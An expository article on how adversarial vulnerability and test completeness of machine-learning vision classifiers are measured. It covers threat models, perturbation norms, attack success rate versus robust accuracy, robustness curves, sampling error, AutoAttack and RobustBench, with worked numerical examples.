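# Measuring vulnerability and test completeness in machine-learning computer vision

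## What a vulnerability test of a vision model measures

In a vulnerability test of a computer vision model, testers attack the model under conditions they state beforehand and record where it fails. The model may classify photographs, find pedestrians in video or outline tumours in a scan. Readers of the results will want to know how vulnerable the model was to the attacks tried, and how wide a range of attacks and conditions the test covered. The same percentage score means something different for a model tested against one kind of attack on daylight photographs than for a model tested against ten kinds on photographs from rainy nights.

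The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has a project, P3157, to write a *Recommended Practice for Vulnerability Test for Machine Learning Models*. Its scope covers definitions of vulnerabilities in models and their training processes, ways to select and apply test means, criteria for when a test is complete and may end, and metrics for both vulnerabilities and test completeness. IEEE approved the project on 24 March 2022. As of June 2026, its status was still "Active PAR" (Project Authorization Request), which means that IEEE has authorized drafting but has not approved a text. Drafters normally have 48 months from authorization to final approval, according to the *Operating Procedures* of a different IEEE group, the P1076 Working Group. For P3157 that period ended in March 2026, but IEEE continued to list the project as active. Until IEEE approves a text, testers have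 to take their metrics from other standards and from research papers.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and outputs one label from a fixed list. It receives the image as a grid of numbers. Each pixel of a colour photograph has three brightness values, for red, green and blue, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. Images in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the numbers in the previous layer. The last layer produces a score for each class, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. During training, an algorithm uses images with known labels to adjust the network's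 parameters and reduce the loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse.

An adversarial example is an image altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a robin that VGG-19, an older classifier, labels correctly with 98.23% confidence. After each pixel is changed by at most 4 brightness steps out of 255, the network outputs a wrong class, although a person cannot see the difference.

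They made the image with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For every pixel value, FGSM computes whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and then moves all the values by the same amount ε in the harmful direction, once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Here x is the original image, y its true label, f the classifier and L the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many such steps, usually smaller, and after each one brings the image back within the permitted range.

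*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the general definition that, for a distance measure D and a limit ε, an image x′ is an adversarial example for x if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. Some papers also require that the model classified x correctly, while others accept any x′ whose label differs from the label of x. The definition assumes that a change within ε does not alter the true class of the image.

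### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A threat model limits the attacker by stating what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Without limits, an attacker could paint over the photograph or rewrite the network's parameters, and every model would fail. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness tends to be either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

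An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must make it give a particular one. Sometimes the attacker benefits from errors in only one direction. For example, someone trying to get an explicit picture past a content filter gains nothing when the filter blocks a harmless one.

Vulnerability tests differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the outputs, or build and attack a substitute model in the hope that the resulting images also fool the target. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National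 Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that testers assume full knowledge to measure the worst case, even though black-box attacks are more practical. The attacker's level of knowledge can change the result considerably. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), which concerns models that label changes between satellite images from two dates, reports that attacks transferred directly from another architecture are substantially weaker than white-box attacks. A tester with only transferred attacks could easily conclude that a model is stable when the attacks failed because the tester's access was restricted.

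The permitted change is usually set by a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make to an image, measured in a stated norm. Limiting the attacker's computing time is a poor choice. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that if two defences fall to the same attacks, one that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

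### Measuring the size of a change

A norm turns a set of pixel changes into one number. For example, if an attacker raises the first pixel of a four-pixel grey image by 3 brightness steps, lowers the second by 4 and leaves the others alone, the change is (3, −4, 0, 0).

- L0 counts the values that changed: 2. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, but the literature treats it as one.)
- L1 adds up the sizes of the changes: 3 + 4 = 7.
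- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(3² + 4²) = 5.
- L∞, read "L-infinity", is the largest single change: 4.

The choice of norm decides which attacks count as small. Two further changes to the same four pixels make this plain:

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4, 0, 0) | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| (12, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (3, 3, 3, 3) | 4 | 12 | 6 | 3 |

An L∞ budget of 4 allows the faint overall shift (3, 3, 3, 3) but not the single bright dot (12, 0, 0, 0). An L0 budget of 1 allows the dot but not the shift, and under L1 both changes have the same size, 12. Budgets under different norms also can't be compared directly. On a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values rescaled from 0 to 1, an attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within an L∞ budget of 8/255, but the change has an L2 size of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74.

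Real attackers do not necessarily keep their changes to an image within a norm bound. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded threat models are highly limited. They defend using them because a vision model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too, although success under them does not imply success under the more realistic ones.

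### Attacks in use, attacks on training data and ordinary corruption

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters images after the model has gone into use. A poisoning attack happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. In backdoor poisoning, for example, the attacker adds training images that contain a small white square, so that the model learns to give a chosen label whenever the square appears. The attacker can later add the square to any image they want the model to misclassify. An evasion test can miss this backdoor because the model behaves normally on images without the square, and a search among faint pixel changes is unlikely to produce one.

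Fog, sensor noise and motion blur also degrade images, but nobody selects them to hurt the model. IEEE's *Standard for Robustness Testing and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Image Recognition* (2023) has indicators for both common corruption and adversarial attacks. Testing against corruption relies on random sampling, which is bad at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. They argue that when a strong adversary searches for a failure and finds none, this is strong evidence that random events will not cause one either.

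That inference holds only for the changes the test permits. Dense fog can shift most pixels by much more than eight brightness steps, so a search within 8/255 does not cover it. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* notes that its adversarial comparison does not establish robustness to natural corruption.

### Vulnerability, fault, robustness and risk

A fault is a flaw in design or implementation that causes errors with no attacker present. For example, the software around a road-sign classifier might swap the red and blue channels before it passes images to the network. Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws outside their taxonomy. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker within some threat model can exploit, as when someone puts black and white stickers on a stop sign and the classifier outputs a speed limit. A network can be vulnerable even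 if every line of code does what its writer meant, because the weakness can lie in the parameters that training produced.

The international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, as quoted by ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under any circumstances". A test campaign is the whole set of images, attacks, settings and runs that testers use on one model. No campaign can cover every circumstance, so testers can measure robustness only to the changes they have specified.

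Risk depends on how and where a model is used. Vassilev and colleagues describe it as a combination of how much a possible event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. The same stickers may defeat the same network in a quiz app for learner drivers and in a car that brakes based on the network's output. The network is equally vulnerable in both, but only the failure in the car could kill someone, and tests of the network alone cannot measure that difference.

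### Complete with respect to what?

Software engineers have long used coverage criteria to measure how much of a program their tests have tried. A coverage criterion is a rule that lists test requirements, and coverage is the share of those requirements that the tests fulfill. If the rule is to execute every statement, and the tests execute 45 of 50, coverage is 90%. The rationale, according to *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025), is that tests that cover more statements are more likely to find a problem in the code.

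Statement coverage is of little use for testing neural networks because a typical image classifier performs the same arithmetic for every image, so the first photograph already brings coverage close to 100%. Researchers have therefore counted neurons instead. If a network has 200 neurons and the test images together push 150 of them above a set activation, neuron coverage is 75%. Both the choice of activation level and the decision to count single neurons rather than combinations need justifying. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, identifies the choice of which internal components or behaviour patterns to exercise as a central challenge. Some of the criteria it covers have no defined upper limit. One of them counts the distinct patterns formed by the most active neurons, so a tester can report that a campaign produced 4,000 patterns but not what share of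 the possible patterns that represents.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) reviews eight requirements that Yuan and colleagues proposed for a good coverage criterion. For example, the criterion should describe a neuron's continuous output accurately, need little computation to update as new test images arrive, and have no settings for the user to tune. Such requirements help to make a criterion precise and practical, but only experiments can show whether a test campaign with higher coverage finds more errors.

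Test completeness is how much of a stated target a campaign has exercised. The target may be the inputs, the network's internal states or the attacks. For example, a campaign might test the road-sign classifier with 1,000 photographs, all taken on dry days, and one attack method. It would cover one of the four cells, or 25%, in a grid of day and night by dry and wet. It might also cover 75% of the 200 neurons, and it would cover 20% of a list of five attack methods. All three figures are correct, but none can substitute for another. Even using every attack on the list would not show whether the list was adequate. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the literature on adversarial robustness, includes "a fixed attack suite represents safety" among eight assumptions that the literature relies on but never explicitly validates.

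### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable on the image attacked, because anyone can run the model on the altered image and confirm the error. This holds only if the attacker kept to the threat model, which is worth checking. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) had to correct an earlier version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* because a bug had produced perturbations ten times larger than the defence's stated bound.

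A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. A model is vulnerable at an image x if some permitted image x′ fools it, and robust at x if none does. On a CIFAR-10 image with an L∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values can move up to eight steps in either direction. That gives up to 17 settings per value and up to 17³⁰⁷², or roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰, permitted images, of which an attack tries a tiny fraction. If it finds none that fools the model, that failure alone does not show whether the model is robust or the attack was too weak to find an adversarial example that exists, the two explanations given in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022).

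Weak attacks are common enough for this to matter in practice. In *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), the classifier ConvNeXT-L had 100% accuracy on clean images from ten classes, 89.4% under the single-step FGSM attack and 8.4% under PGD. A tester who used only FGSM would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness. PGD is not always enough either. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a model that appeared to keep about 90.8% accuracy on a sample of CIFAR-10 images under gradient-based attack. Its true robust accuracy, the share of all test images still classified correctly after attack within the budget, was below 20%.

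The usual cause of overestimated robustness is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients become useless to the attacker even though adversarial images still exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) also lists poor attack settings, such as too few steps, and too narrow a range of attacks. Zhang and colleagues examined a defence that combines a network's intermediate results at several noisy image resolutions, and found that both the randomness and the combining severely masked the gradients. After they adapted their attack to the defence and corrected the bug, robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255 fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

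Zimmermann and colleagues devised a test for detecting weak attacks. They keep all of the network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to separate mildly altered copies of an image from copies exactly at the limit of the perturbation budget. The resulting model has an adversarial example by construction, so an adequate attack should find one. They then run the original evaluation's attack on this model. The evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed this test. Later attacks had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because an attack that finds the planted example may still miss a natural one in the unmodified network.

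Accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and further attacks can only lower it. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) labels its results as upper bounds for this reason. For one classifier of handwritten digits, the paper's own attack gave an upper bound more than 22 percentage points below the one from PGD. A lower bound requires a proof that covers every permitted image at once, however many attacks have failed. Certified accuracy is based on such proofs.

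## Attack success rate, robust accuracy and the smallest successful perturbation

Suppose testers attack two classifiers, A and B, on ten photographs. For each photograph, they look for the smallest L∞ change that makes the model output a wrong label. The table gives these changes in brightness steps of 1/255, where 0 means the model was wrong before any attack. Each row is sorted from the easiest image to break to the hardest, so the third entry for A and the third entry for B may come from different photographs.

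| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| Model B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 18 | 20 |

For now, assume that the search was perfect and that no smaller change would have worked.

### Three rates from one test

Clean accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly before any attack. It is 8 of 10 for A and 9 of 10 for B. Robust accuracy is the share of all images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. These are the images whose smallest successful change is larger than the budget ε. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images classified correctly before the attack that the model misclassifies after it.

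| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8 | ASR at 8 | Robust accuracy at 12 | ASR at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 0% (0 of 8) | 0% | 100% (8 of 8) |
| Model B | 90% | 50% | 44.4% (4 of 9) | 50% | 44.4% (4 of 9) |

At a budget of 8, the attack succeeds on none of the images A had classified correctly and on nearly half of those B had classified correctly. Raising the budget to 12 makes it succeed on all of A's images but no more of B's.

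Anyone who knows two of the three rates can compute the third. Let N be the number of images, M the number that the model classifies correctly at first, and K the number of those that survive the attack. Clean accuracy is M/N, robust accuracy is K/N, and ASR is (M − K)/M, or 1 − K/M. Dividing both K and M by N gives

ASR = 1 − robust accuracy / clean accuracy

For B at a budget of 8, the ASR is 1 − 0.5/0.9 = 0.444. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the same relationship. One of its CIFAR-10 networks has a clean accuracy of 78.87% and a robust accuracy of 62.37% at an L2 budget of 0.5. The formula gives an ASR of 20.92%, matching the reported figure.

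ASR on its own can flatter a bad model. A classifier that outputs "cat" for every image has a clean accuracy of 10% on ten equally common classes. No attack can change its output, so its ASR is 0%. A milder case occurs among the networks that Wei and colleagues tested. They used adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack has altered, and compared several attacks for producing those images. Two of the resulting networks share an architecture, ResNet-50:

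| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIFGSM | 78.86% | 61.78% | 21.66% |
| VNIFGSM | 62.17% | 49.17% | 20.91% |

The VNIFGSM network has the lower ASR, but it misclassifies about 51% of all images under attack, compared with 38% for the other network. Its ASR is lower only because it classified fewer images correctly before the attack. Without the clean accuracy, a reader can't tell whether a lower ASR reflects greater robustness or fewer correct answers to begin with.

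The formula for attack success rate (ASR) also requires clean and robust accuracy to be measured on the same images, which testers do not always do. *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit for training robust vision models, measures clean accuracy on 50,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but robust accuracy on 5,000 of them. Combining these figures gives only an approximate ASR.

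The other condition is that an image the model misclassified before the attack must still count as wrong afterwards. Attacks occasionally make the model classify such an image correctly by accident. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) defines accuracy under attack as the share of attacked images that receive the correct label, whether or not the model classified them correctly beforehand. If an attack at budget 8 happened to correct image 1 of model B, accuracy under this definition would be 60%, and the formula would give an ASR of 33% instead of the true 44%. Wei and colleagues avoid the problem by counting only images that the model classified correctly both before and after the attack.

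### How the denominator changes the figure

Researchers use "attack success rate" for more than one fraction. Dong and colleagues divide by the initially correct images when the attack is untargeted. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, divide by all the images in the test set. Under their definition, an image that was wrong from the start counts as a success with a change of size 0. A tester could also divide the newly broken images by all images, which gives the number of percentage points that the attack took off the model's accuracy. At a budget of 8, the three fractions come out as follows:

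| What the tester divides | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Newly broken images by initially correct images | 0/8 = 0% | 4/9 = 44.4% |
| All images wrong under attack by all images | 2/10 = 20% | 5/10 = 50% |
| Newly broken images by all images | 0/10 = 0% | 4/10 = 40% |

A reader told that an attack "succeeds on 20%" of images against A would conclude that it worked one time in five, although it changed no outcomes. The second row is 100% minus robust accuracy, so it adds no information to a report that already gives robust accuracy. The three fractions are nearly equal when clean accuracy is close to 100%, but they differ more for adversarially trained networks, which make more errors on clean images. The first network from Wei and colleagues has an ASR of 20.92% over its initially correct images and 37.63% over all images.

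Definitions can also change within one paper. Dong and colleagues divide by the initially correct images for untargeted attacks but by all images for targeted attacks, which succeed when the model outputs the label the attacker chose. Wei and colleagues divide by all images to calculate robust accuracy in their main results. When they test whether adversarial examples made on one network also fool another, they count only the images that the second network classified correctly before the attack. By that count, one of their DenseNet-121 networks has a "robust accuracy" of 94.65%. They report a clean accuracy of 82.49% for a DenseNet-121 trained in the same way. If it is the same network, it classifies about 78% of all images correctly under the transferred attack.

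The rest of this account uses ASR for the share of initially correct images.

### Finding the smallest successful change

The minimum perturbation of an image is the smallest change, in a chosen norm, that makes the model err on it. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write it as an optimisation problem:

find the δ with the smallest ‖δ‖ₚ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ is a valid image

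Here δ is the change, p specifies the norm, and a valid image has pixel values within the permitted range. No formula solves this problem for a neural network, so attackers search step by step. Minimum-norm attacks search directly for the smallest successful change, while fixed-budget attacks, such as PGD, search for any change within a given ε that causes an error.

A tester can still find the minimum with a fixed-budget attack by running it repeatedly. Dong and colleagues do this with a binary search, which halves the range of possible answers with each run. Suppose the tester knows that the attack succeeds against model B on image 4 at a budget of 16. In four more runs, the attack succeeds at 8, fails at 4, succeeds at 6 and fails at 5, so the minimum is 6.

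In practice, an attack may miss the smallest successful change to an image x, so the size d(x) of the smallest one it finds is at least as large as the true minimum. Suppose that the attack on image 5 of model B misses the change of size 7 and finds only one of size 9. The measured robust accuracy at budget 8 is then 60% instead of 50%, but at budget 12 it is still the correct 50%. A miss therefore distorts the result only at budgets between the true minimum and the size that the attack found.

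The result also depends on how the tester defines an adversarial example. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) finds that the common definitions are nearly equivalent when the model is accurate and the changes are small. They give different results for images that the model mislabels before any change. The table for A and B counts any label other than the true one as an error, so these images have a distance of 0. If the tester instead looks for a change in the model's original label, their distance is positive, and a change from a wrong label to the right one counts as a success.

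### Combining several attacks image by image

Different attacks often fail on different images. Suppose that the perfect search on model B is replaced by two ordinary attacks, P and Q, and that they find these changes on images 2 to 5:

| | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack P | 2 | 3 | 11 | 9 |
| Attack Q | 10 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Smaller of the two | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

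Neither attack breaks images 6 to 10 within a budget of 8. At that budget, P breaks images 2 and 3, for an ASR of 2 of 9, or 22.2%. Q breaks images 3, 4 and 5, for an ASR of 3 of 9, or 33.3%. An attacker who can use either attack on each image breaks images 2, 3, 4 and 5, for an ASR of 4 of 9, or 44.4%. Robust accuracy is 70% under P, 60% under Q and 50% under the two combined.

The tester needs the result for each image, because the correct answer can't be calculated from the two success rates alone. Adding the rates gives 5 of 9, which counts image 3 twice, averaging them gives 2.5 of 9, and reporting only the better attack gives 3 of 9. Combining the results image by image does not exaggerate the vulnerability, because each success is an actual error.

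For distances, the tester keeps the smallest change that any attack found on each image, as in the last row of the table. Scionis and colleagues call this worst case across a pool of attacks the "attack frontier".

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses this rule for what it calls ensemble accuracy. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly both unmodified and after each of four attacks: FGSM, PGD with 20 steps, PGD with 100 steps, and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Because the unmodified image must also be classified correctly, an attack that accidentally corrects an error can't raise the score.

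Results in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) show how much the choice of attack can matter. The paper tests face-recognition networks with defences meant to protect the privacy of their training data. One of them, a ResNet-152 with a defence named MID, has a test accuracy of 95.0%. Four attacks on 1,024 images at an L∞ budget of 0.031, which is about 8/255, left these robust accuracies:

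| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square | 88.8% |
| FAB, targeted | 16.9% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 0.9% |
| Auto-PGD, untargeted | 0.9% |
| All four, image by image | 0% |

Even the two strongest attacks each left about nine images standing, and at least one other attack broke every one of those.

### The robustness curve, its median and its area

Testers who have a distance for every image can compute robust accuracy at any budget without running another attack. The robustness curve plots the result:

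ρ(ε) = (number of images with d(x) > ε) / (number of all images)

It starts at the clean accuracy when ε is 0 and can only fall as ε grows. For the two models it runs as follows:

| Budget | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Model B | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 0% |

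A's curve is flat up to a budget of 9 and then drops to zero within four steps. B's curve starts falling almost immediately, levels off at 50% from 7 to 14, and reaches zero only at 20. The curves cross, so which model ranks first depends on the budget the tester picks. Scionis and colleagues note that best-practice guidelines have long recommended reporting the whole curve, while current benchmarks report a single point.

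Some researchers summarise the distances by their median, the middle value when they are sorted. With ten images, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth values. The medians are almost the same, 10 for A and (7 + 14)/2 = 10.5 for B, although half of B's images fail at budgets too small to change any of A's results. The median also depends on which images the tester includes. If the tester leaves out the images that were wrong from the start, A's median stays at 10, but B's rises to 14.

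The median has a practical advantage over the mean. When an attack finds no adversarial example for an image, the tester has no distance to include in the mean. The median can still be computed as long as the attack fails on fewer than half of the images.

One can also fix the success rate and find the budget needed to reach it. An attacker needs a budget of 10 against A and 14 against B to break at least half of the initially correct images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used this measure to compare the same pictures at different resolutions, and found that the change needed for a fixed success rate shrank systematically as resolution increased.

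The area under the robustness curve equals the mean distance. Each of the N images adds 1/N to the height of the curve from a budget of 0 up to its own distance d(x), and nothing beyond that. It therefore contributes a strip of height 1/N and width d(x) to the area. The sum of all the strips is the sum of the distances divided by N:

area = (1/N) · Σ d(x)

For model A, the curve has a height of 0.8 for the first nine steps, then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for one step each. The area under it is 7.2 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 8.2. The distances add up to 82, so their mean is 82/10, which is also 8.2. For model B, the distances add up to 101, so both the mean and the area are 10.1. By this measure B is more robust, although it is 30 points behind A at a budget of 8.

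That verdict depends on the largest budget included in the area. Up to a budget of 8, the area is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 for A and 5.8 for B, so A scores higher. The full area also counts B's robustness to changes of 14 to 20 steps, which may be larger than any attacker in the threat model could make.

Cinà and colleagues use the area mainly to compare attacks on one model, where a smaller area means a stronger attack. They warn against comparing areas between models with different clean accuracies, because the area depends on where the curve starts. In the example, initially misclassified images add nothing to the area, and A has two of them while B has one. The mean distance over the initially correct images is 82/8 = 10.25 steps for A and 101/9 = 11.2 for B, which reduces the gap between the models from 1.9 steps to about 1.

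### How much a score can vary by chance

A test set is only a sample of the images that a model could receive, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. If the tester draws n images independently at random and the true accuracy under the attack is p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. For p = 50% and n = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, so the margin is about 3 points either way. The margin falls slowly, because a tester needs four times as many images to halve it:

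| Number of test images | 10 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin at 50% accuracy, in points | ±31 | ±3.1 | ±2.0 | ±1.4 | ±1.0 |

With ten images, the 30-point gap between A and B at budget 8 could easily be chance. The example shows how the measures work, but real tests need many more images. Dong and colleagues used all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 but only 1,000 from ImageNet. The margin of error is a little wider for ASR than for robust accuracy, because ASR counts only the images the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model classifies 750 of 1,000 images correctly and the attack then succeeds on half of those, the margin for ASR is ±3.6 points.

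*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 robust ImageNet models on 1,000 images. Four of them had robust accuracies of 49.5%, 49.6%, 49.6% and 50.1%. Each figure has a margin of error of 3 points, so the differences are too small to rank these four models.

When two models are tested on the same images, comparing their results image by image is more precise than comparing two separate margins of error. Only the images on which exactly one model fails affect the difference between their scores. Suppose that, under attack, one model classifies 500 of 1,000 images correctly and another classifies 530 correctly. On 20 images only the first model is correct, and on 50 only the second is. The standard error of the difference is then about √70/1,000, or 0.8 percentage points, which gives a margin of error of 1.6 points, so the second model's 3-point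 lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If the models had been tested on two separate samples of 1,000 images, the margin would be 4.4 points, and the same lead could easily be due to chance. Testers should therefore publish the outcome for every image along with the totals.

The ± figure that researchers report with robust accuracy often leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test images. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) gives a robust accuracy of 50.45 ± 0.20% on CIFAR-10. The 0.20 is the standard deviation over four training runs with different random starting points, all tested on the same 10,000 images, so it measures only how much the score varies with retraining. On 10,000 new images, a single network's score could easily change by a percentage point.

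Sampling error is also separate from the error caused by a weak attack. If an attack misses adversarial examples on a tenth of the images, a larger test set makes the estimate of robust accuracy more precise but doesn't correct the overestimate. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests on only a quarter of the CIFAR images and leaves out one of the usual attacks, which it considers too weak to matter. Its scores are about 0.5 points higher than the published ones for the same models. Using a smaller sample can raise or lower a score, but leaving out an attack can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

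### AutoAttack

If developers chose their own attacks, a high score could just mean that they chose weak ones. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, the same four as in the face-recognition example, and the user doesn't have to tune their settings. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that AutoAttack has been tried on more than 50 models.

The first is untargeted Auto-PGD, or APGD. It works like PGD but adjusts its step size according to its progress. It chooses a direction using cross-entropy, the loss used to train most classifiers, which is small when the model gives the true class a probability close to 1.

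An attack that uses the gradient of cross-entropy can fail on a vulnerable model because the model's scores are far apart, even if its developer didn't intend this. Suppose a network gives the true class a score of 5, a second class 3 and two others 1 each. If the developer multiplies all the scores by 100, the ranking of the classes stays the same for every image, so the network is exactly as vulnerable as before. But with scores of 500, 300, 100 and 100, the probability of the true class is so close to 1 that it rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The loss and its gradient are then 0, so the attack has no direction in which to change the image.

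The second attack, targeted APGD, therefore uses a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, where logits are the raw class scores. It divides the gap between the scores of the true class and a target class by the gap between the highest score and the average of the third and fourth highest. Rescaling the scores doesn't change this ratio, so it no longer hides the direction. The original scores give (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, and the multiplied ones give (500 − 300)/(500 − 100) = 0.5.

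The third attack, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack that searches for the nearest point where the model's label changes to a chosen target. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients and is included to catch gradient masking. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change if it brings the model closer to an error.

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, trying each one only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. An image counts as robust if it survives all four, so the final figure combines the attacks' results image by image.

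On well-behaved models the later attacks may add little. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports that FAB and Square broke no images beyond those that the two versions of APGD had already broken, and takes this as consistent with an absence of gradient masking. Ordinary PGD is less reliable. In the measurements of 17 ImageNet models, at an L∞ budget of 4/255, AutoAttack gave lower figures than PGD with 100 steps:

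| Model | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 (Chen, 2024) | 48.4% | 42.4% |
| XCiT-S12 (Debenedetti, 2022) | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| ViT-S with ConvStem (Singh, 2023) | 51.8% | 49.5% |

The gap is 6 points for the WideResNet and 2.3 for the ViT. The WideResNet ranks above the XCiT under PGD and below it under AutoAttack, although a difference of 0.7 points on 1,000 images is too small to establish the order.

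Tests that use the same attack can differ because programmers have implemented it in different ways. Cinà and colleagues scored implementations by how close they came to the best result from any attack in their collection. On CIFAR-10, the APGD attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function.

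### RobustBench and the best scores in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks robust image classifiers, using AutoAttack as its standard test. Its organisers set it up because it was still unclear which methods worked, despite thousands of papers on robustness. An attack designed for one particular defence is often stronger than AutoAttack, but it takes a lot of time and can't be standardised. The organisers instead restrict entry to models that have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and do not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. A standard attack is most likely to fail on models outside these limits.

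The restrictions do not prevent every overestimate of robustness, so RobustBench lists both the AutoAttack result and the "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any accepted evaluation has found. The organisers rank models by the best known figure. In most rows the two figures are equal or within a few hundredths of a percentage point, but one 2021 model with a component based on differential equations has 71.28% under AutoAttack and 64.20% after testers added adversarial examples made on the network it was built from. Another model, from 2020, fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when testers restarted the Square attack 30 times.

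In April 2026, the model with the highest robust accuracy in the CIFAR-10 table for an L∞ budget of 8/255 was a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images. Its robust accuracy was 73.71% and its clean accuracy was 93.68%, so its ASR was 1 − 73.71/93.68, or 21.3%. An ordinary classifier in the same table had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

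The highest best known figure among the models of each record year shows how progress has gone:

| Year of the model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

No model from 2025 or 2026 has taken first place in this table. That may reflect a lack of submissions as much as a lack of progress.

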